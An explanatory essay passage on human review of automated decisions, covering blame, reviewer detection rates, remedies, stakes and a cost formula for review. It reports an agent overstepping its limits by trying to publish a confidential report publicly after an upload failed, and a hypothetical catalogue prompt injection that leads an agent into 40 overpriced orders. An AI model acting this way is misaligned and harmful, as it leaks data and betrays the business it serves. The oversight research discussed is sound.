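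Compensation alone may not prevent the next wrongful suspension. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that knowing who pays does not settle who is responsible, and that a rich company may simply absorb the cost. Suppose the model wrongly suspends ten couriers a day, each of whom loses 450 euros, but only one in 20 makes a claim. The company pays out an average of 225 euros a day. If another analyst would cost 300 euros a day, the company saves money by not hiring one. Liability also tends to require provable harm, but a manager who knowingly launches an unsafe model deserves criticism even if no courier happens to be harmed.

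### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

The courier can be compensated even if the analyst wasn't at fault, so the company can judge the analyst by what she was able to do. It would be fair to blame her only if she had the information, time, skill, authority and protection to decide otherwise.

| What she needed | What she had | What the company could have provided |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A score and a short summary | The location trace, the photographs and the courier's own account |
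| Time | 18 seconds | About five minutes |
| Skill | No training in how location data go wrong | Practice on old cases, including some with lost signals |
| Authority | Permission to refuse a suspension only if a team leader agreed | The final say on each case |
| Protection | A manager who counted every refusal against her | An assurance that no one would penalise a refusal she could explain |

She needed all five. An hour per case would not have helped her much without the location trace, and she could have made little use of the trace in 18 seconds. Protection is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't appear on the screen or in the job description. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use a weapon lawfully but have not learned to resist pressure from superiors to use it unlawfully. An analyst on a temporary contract may find it just as hard to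 refuse 30 suspensions in a morning.

The test does not excuse everything she might have done. If she told her manager that she had read each file when she hadn't, she is to blame for the lie. If she had all five and still approved the suspension without opening the trace, she is at fault for that too, and the model's high score does little to excuse her.

The company should then apply the same test to the people above her. The operations manager had months to prepare, could have asked for the rate of wrongful suspensions, and had the authority to raise the threshold or hire more analysts. Unless her own director stopped her, she is more to blame for the courier's lost week than the analyst is. The tracing condition also requires a company to have someone like her in place beforehand, who understands the system and accepts that she must answer for it. Occasionally nobody will be at fault,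 for example if the phone had a defect that no reasonable test would have revealed. The company may still owe the courier his wages and should give him an explanation, but it has no reason to discipline the analyst.

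## How often reviewers catch the system's errors

The fraud analyst who approved a wrongful suspension had only 18 seconds and a short summary, but reviewers with more time and better information also miss many mistakes. Their detection rate, the share of wrong decisions they catch, varies widely between experiments. It means little without their false-alarm rate, the share of correct decisions they object to, because a reviewer who objected to everything would have a perfect detection rate.

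### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, by default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial that compared user approval with the automated check.

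The company hired 1,053 paid testers to work in a coding environment built for the trial. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89 per cent).

Having people catch what the software check missed would have achieved very little in the trial, because the testers blocked only six of those 116 commands. They would have blocked about 16 if they had done as well on these commands as on the whole set, so the commands the software missed seem to have been hard for people too.

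The testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate stayed the same.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and a user refuses 2 per cent of the harmless ones. She would approve about 97 per cent of all requests if she caught every dangerous one, and about 98 per cent if she caught none.

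The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which is more telling. Some of those plans may be sound but not what the user wanted. Still, people evidently read a plan more closely than the next command in a long series, perhaps because plans arrive less often and describe something they care about. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, which is a mistake if the agent later departs from the plan.

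There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 13.6 per cent directly to an accounts department. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a clerk may look harder at a payment that could cost her employer money. Reading a computer command is also very different from reading an invoice. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it wanted to make the default, and it does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the trial, which a buyer would also need to know.

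Anthropic's data from real use also favour the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice seems slightly at odds with a trial in which people missed about six dangerous commands in seven, but it makes sense if people pay more attention when they review a few important changes than when they have just clicked through 50 requests.

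### What experts miss

Doctors did better than the testers but also missed most of the errors that researchers had planted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on automated checks of clinical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and were about as good at noticing omissions as false statements.

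In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. When errors are rare, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent can mean that most objections are mistaken. Suppose the delivery company's software approves 1,000 invoices, ten of them wrongly, and a clerk reviews them with the same two rates. She will object to four or five of the wrong approvals and 99 of the right ones, so only about one objection in 24 will be justified. If each objection leads to a phone call, the company can sort out the mistaken ones, but if her decision is final, 99 valid invoices will go unpaid.

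The clerk might not even do that well. About a quarter of the ratings in the experiment contained planted errors, so the experts had plenty of practice at finding them, while she would see one wrong invoice in a hundred. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They did so 21 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong and 17 per cent when it was right. A company that counted only changed ratings would therefore have learned little about which errors its experts had noticed.

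### Following fair and unfair advice alike

Discrimination in hiring is harder to catch than a planted error because each choice between two applicants can look acceptable on its own. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) tested whether professionals would correct such discrimination. The study, led from the European Commission's research centre, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

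The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train models that predicted how each applicant would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" models ignored both. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, as an employer or a lender, and earned money based on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some worked alone, some saw the fair model's grades and some saw the generic model's. The researchers told those who saw grades which model had produced them, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

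The professionals did not follow either model very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the model they had.

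But even after a warning, they were no more reluctant to follow the discriminatory model than the fair one. A human check on bias works only if people reject biased advice more often than fair advice. Professionals who worked alone had tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the discriminatory model discriminated against women. The discriminatory model also shifted choices against Italians. Adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a job, and participants in later workshops objected to the choice of applicant characteristics, though they thought the set-up resembled real situations.

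Biased advice can have a much stronger effect than this. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw recommendations from a racially biased AI and chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates. How often people follow advice therefore varies, but in both experiments the bias affected their decisions.

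### When people did correct the software

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have reduced an AI's bias. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommendation model has first given them a list of 100 candidates, which they may use or ignore. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and, for each way of working, divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's. A ratio of 1 means parity.

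| How the recruiters found candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| Contacting only the AI's top candidates (hypothetical) | 0.70 |
| Searching without the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Using the list, then searching | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found in the later search | 0.88 |

The last two rows show where the improvement came from. When recruiters picked candidates from the AI's list, their picks were fairer than the list itself, but not quite as fair as the selections recruiters made without it. The rest of the gain came from candidates they found themselves afterwards. If the delivery company only let its recruiter tick names on a ranked list, it might miss this second, more valuable step.

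The recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, often according to how difficult the job seemed, so the vacancies with and without it may have differed in other ways. Kaya works for Jobindex. The ratio measures gender balance, not whether the candidates suited the job. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so they were probably not just selecting candidates by gender. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny is the most likely explanation, because the ratio rose at each step from the CVs that recruiters viewed to those they opened and the people they contacted.

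In August 2016, a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States began using software that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. Call workers decided whether to investigate, but the highest scores carried a "mandatory" flag, so workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those cases. A technical fault caused the software to calculate some scores from incorrect data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether workers noticed when a score was wrong.

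Reviewers caught the system's errors to some extent. They investigated 66 per cent of cases with a mandatory flag, but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Their suspicions were often right, because more than half of the underrated cases they sent for investigation led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

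These results are better than those of most laboratory experiments, and they come from trained people making serious decisions. But the workers still followed most of the mistaken flags. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the model should have calculated, not necessarily a wrong prediction about a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could hear the caller's account and open the original records, which contained the correct data. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, and the fraud analyst had neither advantage.

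### Whether overriding improves the result

A reviewer can catch real errors and still make the overall result worse by overturning correct decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average, though some of their exceptions may have been wise. The paper concludes that managers often overrule a test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they know something it does not measure. In the Commission's later experiment, professionals also lost money by departing from the models' advice.

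In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed more than 100 experiments. On average, a human and an AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference, measured as Hedges' *g*, was −0.23, where *g* is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Combining the two improved performance when the human was better alone and worsened it when the AI was.

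Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the result might have been out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But, as in the earlier experiments, they did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.35 means the average result from people with AI would beat about 36 per cent of the results from the better of the two alone.

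The second comparison rests on 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few researchers also test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked little of their work. The experiments also cover many kinds of collaboration, such as writing together, not only reviewing. But together the two comparisons show how a company can deceive itself. If the delivery company compares clerks who have software with clerks who don't, it will probably find an improvement. It would have to compare the clerks who have software with the software alone to find out whether the clerks add anything.

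In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) drew a harsher conclusion from the evidence available then. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world, of which 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can provide the oversight expected of them, when the vast majority of research indicates they can't. Worse, he argues, the policies make flawed software seem safe to adopt. Detroit's police chief, for example, said the facial recognition system his force used was wrong 96 per cent of the time. After the system contributed to a wrongful arrest, the police disciplined the detective and kept the system.

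Organisations adopt software because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Green thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one. If software needs many corrections, he thinks the organisation should improve it or stop using it.

Green's argument goes slightly too far. A reviewer who has relevant information that the software lacks can correct it, even if the software is more accurate overall. A clerk who has heard that the warehouse flooded on Tuesday can correct Tuesday's delivery records without being better at spotting forgeries in general. Green himself mentions the Allegheny workers as an exception, and the Danish recruiters are perhaps another. His practical proposal is more convincing. He wants agencies to produce evidence that a particular form of human oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt the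 software. A private company has no public whose approval it could seek, but it can be required to produce the same evidence.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a clerk overlooks a forged invoice because the software did not flag it. In an error of commission, an analyst suspends an honest courier because the software flagged him, although the location trace would have cleared him. Green cites a study in which London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

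Better software can make reviewers less attentive. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". Relaxing is reasonable up to a point, since checks on a reliable system seldom find an error. If one invoice in 500 is wrong and a clerk checks 100 a day, she will have no errors to find on about four days in five. Each of those days gives her more reason to trust the system and no practice at spotting errors. The decline among Anthropic's testers over a single session suggests that attention can fade much faster.

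Time pressure adds to the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that links time pressure and complex tasks to excessive reliance on software. An analyst with 18 seconds has to trust either the score or her own first impression, and the score is at least calculated from data.

Some reviewers also have no independent information to check the system's output against. The Allegheny workers could compare a score with the underlying records, but the fraud analyst had only the system's own summary. An AI agent's log may contain every step, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that the material is long, dense and scattered, and that some of it may not match what the agent did. Even with all this material, the reviewer has little information that is independent of the agent.

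Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to people who supervise AI agents. A clerk who spent ten years matching invoices by hand can probably still tell when something looks wrong, but a successor who has only ever approved the software's matches may never learn to. This is why De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether call workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well as those hired before it.

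There is still little direct evidence that people who supervise agents lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own reports and on early studies of related activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent acts. They also describe how poor review could damage the software. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, making errors even harder for the next reviewer to spot.

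### Remedies that researchers have tested

Two large experiments tested remedies on tasks that resemble the delivery company's. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants with help from an AI's recommendations. They warned some participants that the system could make errors and reminded others of their responsibility for the decision. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, a task much like checking invoices. Some had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and some could earn a bonus for accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in the usual log of an agent's work, then tested new ways of displaying that work.

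| Remedy | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warning reviewers about system errors | Kupfer and colleagues | More checking |
| Reminding reviewers of their responsibility | Kupfer and colleagues | No such increase |
| Requiring a correction for each rejected figure | Beck and colleagues | Reviewers accepted more errors |
| Paying a bonus for accuracy | Beck and colleagues | No consistent effect |
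| Displaying the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | Faster and more confident reviewers, but no meaningful gain in accuracy |
| Training reviewers and telling them to verify | Earlier studies that Green reviews | Automation bias persisted |
| Explaining the software's output | Earlier studies that Green reviews | No better use of predictions, and sometimes more trust in wrong ones |
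| Having reviewers decide before they see the advice | Earlier studies that Green reviews | Better decisions in some experiments |

The easiest lesson to apply is that rejecting an error should take no more effort than accepting it. Accepting a wrong figure took one click, while rejecting it meant finding the right one, so people were more likely to accept it. The referees in Nevada had the same incentive, because they had to revise any AI-drafted ruling they disagreed with. The delivery company could let a clerk reject an invoice with one click and have somebody else correct it.

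Reminders of responsibility did not make people check more, so requiring an analyst's signature may not make the analyst more careful. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite older research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Perhaps people have to expect to explain a decision to somebody, and being told "you are responsible" is not enough. The warning about errors is more promising but has only partial support. Participants who checked more also chose better applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may do both.

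The choice of reviewer may matter more than any of this. In the experiment with company reports, reviewers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age or any other demographic factor. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while enthusiasts tended to accept wrong figures. Companies should still be wary of choosing the most sceptical reviewers, because the professionals in the Commission's experiment were sceptical of good and bad advice alike.

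Evidence on explanations has become more mixed since Green wrote. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from AI that came with explanations, but they call this result exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Both findings may also be true, since an explanation can help a recruiter assess applicants faster and still make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

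Asking the recruiter to form a view before she sees the AI's score has a clearer rationale, because it prevents the score from anchoring her judgement. It also takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Their proposed remedies include regular breaks, rotation between tasks, practice without the software, and planted errors that reveal when a reviewer has stopped paying attention. These ideas are sensible, but mostly they are still only proposals. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers so closely is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results against staff.

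Giving reviewers feedback is another plausible remedy that needs testing. Professionals in the Commission's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This would be easy for invoices, since a forgery usually comes to light, but much harder for hiring, because the company never finds out how good the people it rejected would have been.

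A company can also divide the work between people and software instead of trying to make people better at watching the software. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding is also exploratory. For the packaging supplier's invoices, the software could compare every amount and account number. Whenever the bank details change, the clerk could telephone the supplier to get information that the software does not have.

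## What makes a decision low-stakes or high-stakes

The delivery company cannot telephone every supplier and courier, so it has to choose which decisions a person should spend time on. It makes sense to choose the high-stakes ones, but a decision can be high-stakes in one way and low-stakes in another. A 30-euro refund is a small sum, for example, but a company can refuse it to 100,000 people.

### Five features

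The stakes of a decision are the harm it would cause if it were wrong and took effect. They depend on how bad the harm is, whether anyone can undo it and how fast, who bears it, how many people it affects, and whether those people would notice the mistake and could object.

Official definitions include many of these factors. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe human rights impact*, a glossary entry for companies, lists the gravity of the harm, the number of people it could reach, and how easily they could get back what they had. Any one of these can make an impact severe. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* grades automation projects partly by how long a decision lasts, whether it is reversible, and the system's context. The EU AI Act's *Article 7*, which governs additions to the Act's list of high-risk uses, also mentions imbalances of power,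 people's dependence on the outcome, and their means of redress.

Undoing a harm takes time, and the harm continues in the meantime. An analyst can unlock a courier's account in a minute and the company can pay his lost wages a month later, but by then he may have missed a rent payment. Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, a harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, even if a technical fix is available.

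An irreversible decision also limits how the company can respond to later evidence, a loss that is easy to overlook. *Metis AI* (2026) cites a 1974 result by the economists Arrow and Fisher that when the consequences of a decision are uncertain, the ability to change course later has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. If the company pauses a suspected courier's account for two days, it can still close the account afterwards, but if it closes the account and deletes his ratings at once, it cannot fully restore him when better evidence arrives.

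Who bears the harm matters because it affects who will look for the mistake. A company that pays a forged invoice loses its own money, so it has good reason to investigate. It has less reason to investigate when it wrongly refuses a customer a 30-euro refund, because it keeps the money. The customer at least knows her groceries never came, whereas rejected job candidates, as *HALF* (2025) points out, often cannot see how the decision was made and have no way to challenge it.

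| Feature | Invoice wrongly paid | Refund wrongly refused | Courier wrongly suspended | Applicant wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad | Low: a few hundred euros | Low: 30 euros | High: his livelihood | Medium to high: the chance of a job |
| Undoing it | Medium: easy if the payee is honest, hard if not | Low: a transfer puts it right | Medium: back pay comes late | High: someone else has the job |
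| Who bears it | Low: the company | Medium: the customer | High: a courier who depends on the company | High: an applicant with little power |
| How many | Low: one payment | Low for one refusal, high for a faulty rule | Medium: one fault can affect a whole district | Medium: one model judges everybody |
| Noticing and objecting | Medium: an audit may find it | Low: she notices and can write in | Medium: he notices but may not know why | High: she cannot tell that it was a mistake |

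"High" in the table always means a reason for more concern, but adding up each column can hide the one feature that matters. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that, for software that reads invoices, an average can favour the system that does worse on a critical item, whatever the weights. Suppose the company scores each feature from 1 to 5. A decision with four 1s and a 5 averages 1.8, while one with five 2s averages 2, so the company would focus on the second and neglect the only extreme harm. It would do better to set a separate limit for each feature.

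Each column also describes only one kind of mistake, and the opposite mistake may have very different stakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied software that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. In its illustrative scenario, missing a dangerous day costs 100 times as much as an expert's review, and a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. An expert who is never wrong should then check a forecast of "safe" if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but a forecast of "too warm" only if that chance exceeds 33 per cent. Similarly, the invoice software risks the company's money when it pays and the supplier's when it withholds payment.

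### Where the setting changes the stakes

Suppose a badly written rule refuses 100,000 customers a 30-euro refund they are owed. No customer loses more than 30 euros, but the company wrongly keeps 3 million. Adopting the rule is a separate decision from refusing any one claim, and 3 million euros depend on it, even if one could argue that many small annoyances never add up to a serious harm. The two decisions also call for different checks. Having a clerk spend 2 euros' worth of time on each claim would cost the company 200,000 euros, while testing the rule on old claims before launch might cost a few hundred.

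Small harms that add up are a particular danger with software because it can repeat a mistake exactly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that may reorder supplies up to a fixed value per order. A vendor hides text in its catalogue page telling readers to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows this instruction and places 40 orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would place one bad order. The limit on each order gave little protection because nobody had limited how often the agent could repeat the mistake.

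A late payment can be much more serious than the amount suggests. If a company's software holds a valid 2,000-euro invoice for three weeks, a large supplier will hardly notice, but a small one that has run out of credit may be unable to pay its staff and have to close. Paying the invoice afterwards won't undo the closure. Lonkar makes a similar point about the data on such documents: a date may matter moderately in a search index and critically when it sets a filing deadline. The company may not know every supplier's finances, but it knows which suppliers are small and sell mainly to it, and once one of them calls to say that the money is urgent, it knows that the delay is high-stakes.

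Suppose the company stops rejecting applicants automatically and uses the model only to sort the 400 applications. If the recruiter reads all of them, the order may do little harm. If she stops when she has found five good candidates, usually within the first 40, the other 360 applicants have almost no chance. Those applicants also have no rejection to object to until she fills the job. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat such rankings as high-risk even if recruiters can override them, because the system still appreciably influences the process. This seems right if the recruiter stops at 40, but a little strict if she reads every application.

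An agent's harmless step can lead to an irreversible one. Anthropic describes an incident in which its coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt. Uploading a file is routine, but nobody can reliably take back a confidential report once strangers have copied it. At the delivery company, the refund agent might close a customer's claim, causing another program to delete the photograph of the doorstep, which may have been the courier's only evidence in his appeal.

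A step's stakes depend on how likely the later harm is and whether anything would prevent it. Judging each step by the worst thing that could conceivably follow would make every step high-stakes. If the company keeps deleted photographs for 90 days, for example, closing the claim is harmless again.

Stakes depend on the particular decision and its setting, not on the type of task. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot. An AI model graded each task by its irreversibility, its visibility to outsiders and its impact. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest of the nine fields, yet only about 24 per cent of its conversations were high-stakes. The model graded from the conversation alone, so its grades could not reflect everything about the setting.

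Lists of high-risk tasks are still useful because they are quick to apply and hard for a company to argue its way around. The law relies on them as well as on its own threshold for a significant decision. The European Commission, for example, would not let a provider escape the high-risk class just by adding human involvement. Under the definition used here, adding a reviewer does not lower the stakes either, because a reviewer makes a wrong decision less likely to take effect but does not reduce the harm if it does. Backups and appeals can reduce that harm because they work afterwards.

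### When reviewing each decision pays

High stakes are a reason to prevent mistakes, but reviewers miss some mistakes and introduce others. A company can compare the gains and losses with six quantities:

- *e* is the system's error rate.
- *d* is the reviewer's detection rate.
- *L* is the loss avoided when the reviewer catches an error.
- *c* is the cost of a review.
- *f* is the rate at which the reviewer wrongly overturns correct decisions.
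- *M* is the loss when that happens.

Without review, the average loss per decision is *e* × *L*. With review, the company pays *c* every time, still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, and suffers some new ones. The average loss becomes *c* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M*. Review is worthwhile if this is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M*.

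The left side is what the reviewer saves, and the right side is what the review costs, including the new mistakes. *L* and *M* cover losses to the company and to the person or firm the decision is about. Lonkar derives a similar rule for invoice data, with a single figure for the errors that remain after review. Yu and colleagues describe the underlying comparison as standard. The comparison assumes that the reviewer acts before the decision takes effect.

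The following figures are invented. For the invoice, the error is a payment the company should not have made, and *M* is the cost of delaying a valid one. For the suspension, *L* is roughly two months of a courier's earnings, and *M* is what a cheating courier costs the company after the analyst wrongly clears him.

| | Invoice | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate *e* | 1% | 3% |
| Detection rate *d* | 50% | 50% |
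| Loss avoided *L* | 200 euros | 4,000 euros |
| Cost of a review *c* | 2 euros | 15 euros |
| Wrongly overturned *f* | 1% | 5% |
| Loss when that happens *M* | 20 euros | 500 euros |
| Saving per review | 1.00 euro | 60.00 euros |
| Cost per review | about 2.20 euros | 39.25 euros |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes |

The company loses about 1.20 euros on each invoice it reviews. Even a clerk who caught every error would save only 2.00 euros per invoice, which is less than the review costs. The company could instead review only invoices where a mistake would cost more than about 440 euros. Above that amount, a clerk who catches half the errors saves more than the review costs.

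In the suspension example, human review increases the number of mistakes. Out of 1,000 suspensions, the software gets 30 wrong. The analyst catches 15 of those but also clears 48 or 49 cheats, so the total number of mistakes roughly doubles, to about 64. Yu and colleagues prove that a reviewer improves accuracy only if they are right more often than the model on the cases they review, and this analyst isn't. Her review is still worthwhile because a wrongful suspension costs eight times as much as a cleared cheat, a difference that a company would miss if it only counted mistakes.

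Her review costs more than it saves if she catches fewer than about 33 per cent of errors, and Anthropic's testers fell far short of that rate. False alarms also add to the cost. If she performed like the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos, catching 44 per cent of errors and objecting to 10 per cent of correct decisions, her review would save 52.80 euros per case but cost 63.50.

The company cannot shorten a review without reducing the share of errors it finds. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds about 6 per cent of errors in 18 seconds, 63 per cent in five minutes and 86 per cent in ten. Real reviewers may not follow this curve, but some trade-off between time and detection is hard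 to avoid.

Both calculations also treat each decision as separate. Darapaneni and colleagues consider agents whose unreviewed mistakes feed into later actions. Suppose the expected harm from one unreviewed action is 80 per cent of the cost of reviewing it. The cheapest policy is to review nothing if mistakes stay isolated, but to review about 92 per cent of actions if mistakes spread at the rate they chose for their example. Their model assumes that review prevents all the harm, and they acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. Even so, a company should be wary of applying a formula for single invoices to a chain of actions by an agent.

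### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for dignity. If the analyst's detection rate fell to 25 per cent, her review would cost 39.25 euros and save only 30, giving the company a financial reason to drop it. But the courier may be owed a hearing by someone who can change the outcome, whether or not hearings reduce losses. Some objections to machine decisions do not depend on accuracy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the view that it is wrong to let a machine control life and death, however advanced it becomes. Losing an account is far less grave, but a similar claim could justify keeping the review even when the formula does not, provided that the review gives the courier a real hearing.

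Averages can also conceal unfairness between groups. Suppose 5 per cent of all refused refunds are mistakes, but the figure is 40 per cent for customers in tower blocks, where the couriers' location data fail. If a 2-euro review catches half the errors and never overturns a correct refusal, it saves 75 cents on an average claim, which is less than the review costs, but 6 euros on a claim from a tower block. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) warns that low-stakes decisions can cumulatively perpetuate systemic bias, which is a risk here if these customers are mostly poor or belong to a minority.

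Fairness can also be a reason to reject human review that would otherwise be worth its cost. An analyst might catch 80 per cent of the wrongful suspensions of couriers who speak her language and 20 per cent of the others. If the two groups are equally large, her average is 50 per cent, which is enough to justify the cost of her review, but the review creates a gap between the groups. The company might reasonably prefer to spend the money on better location data.

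*L* and *M* cover only the company and the other party, so they leave out harms to outsiders, which economists call externalities. A forger who gets paid may try the same trick on other firms. If each wrongly paid invoice costs those firms an average of 240 euros or more, reviewing invoices becomes worthwhile. In the suspension case, however, review stops being worthwhile if a cheat whom the analyst clears costs customers another 430 euros in missing groceries.

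Finally, whether review is worth doing depends on the error rate *e*, which the company has to estimate from decisions that somebody has checked. If the software gets 3 per cent of invoices wrong instead of 1 per cent, review saves 3.00 euros and costs 2.19, so it is worth doing. If only 1 per cent of suspensions are wrong, review saves 20 euros and costs 39.75, so it is not worth doing.

If the other figures stay the same, reviewing invoices is worth the cost once the error rate exceeds about 2.2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower, the company would need to check about 135 invoices and find no errors. Even if the true rate is 1 per cent, the company has only about a one-in-four chance of finding none, so it would probably need a larger sample. Lonkar adds that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent, so 135 of those would be much weaker evidence.

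Suspensions are harder to assess, because evidence of a courier's honesty may arrive late or never. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that a company cannot establish its current error rate from its records of past fraud unless it assumes something about how quickly that rate can change. Deng proposes combining such an assumption with audits of randomly chosen cases. In simulated audits on three sets of financial data, assuming that risks stayed constant, software could take over 67 to 84 per cent of decisions. People still had to look at 24 to 46 per cent, partly because they were also auditing the software. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many eventually used up the time it saved.

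Until the company has that evidence, it is safer to assume that the software is worse than it looks. In Lijo's model, when errors are common enough to be worth checking for, underestimating the error rate tenfold can cost nearly five times as much as overestimating it tenfold. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on short briefs containing nine figures each. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs.

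## What the law counts as human involvement

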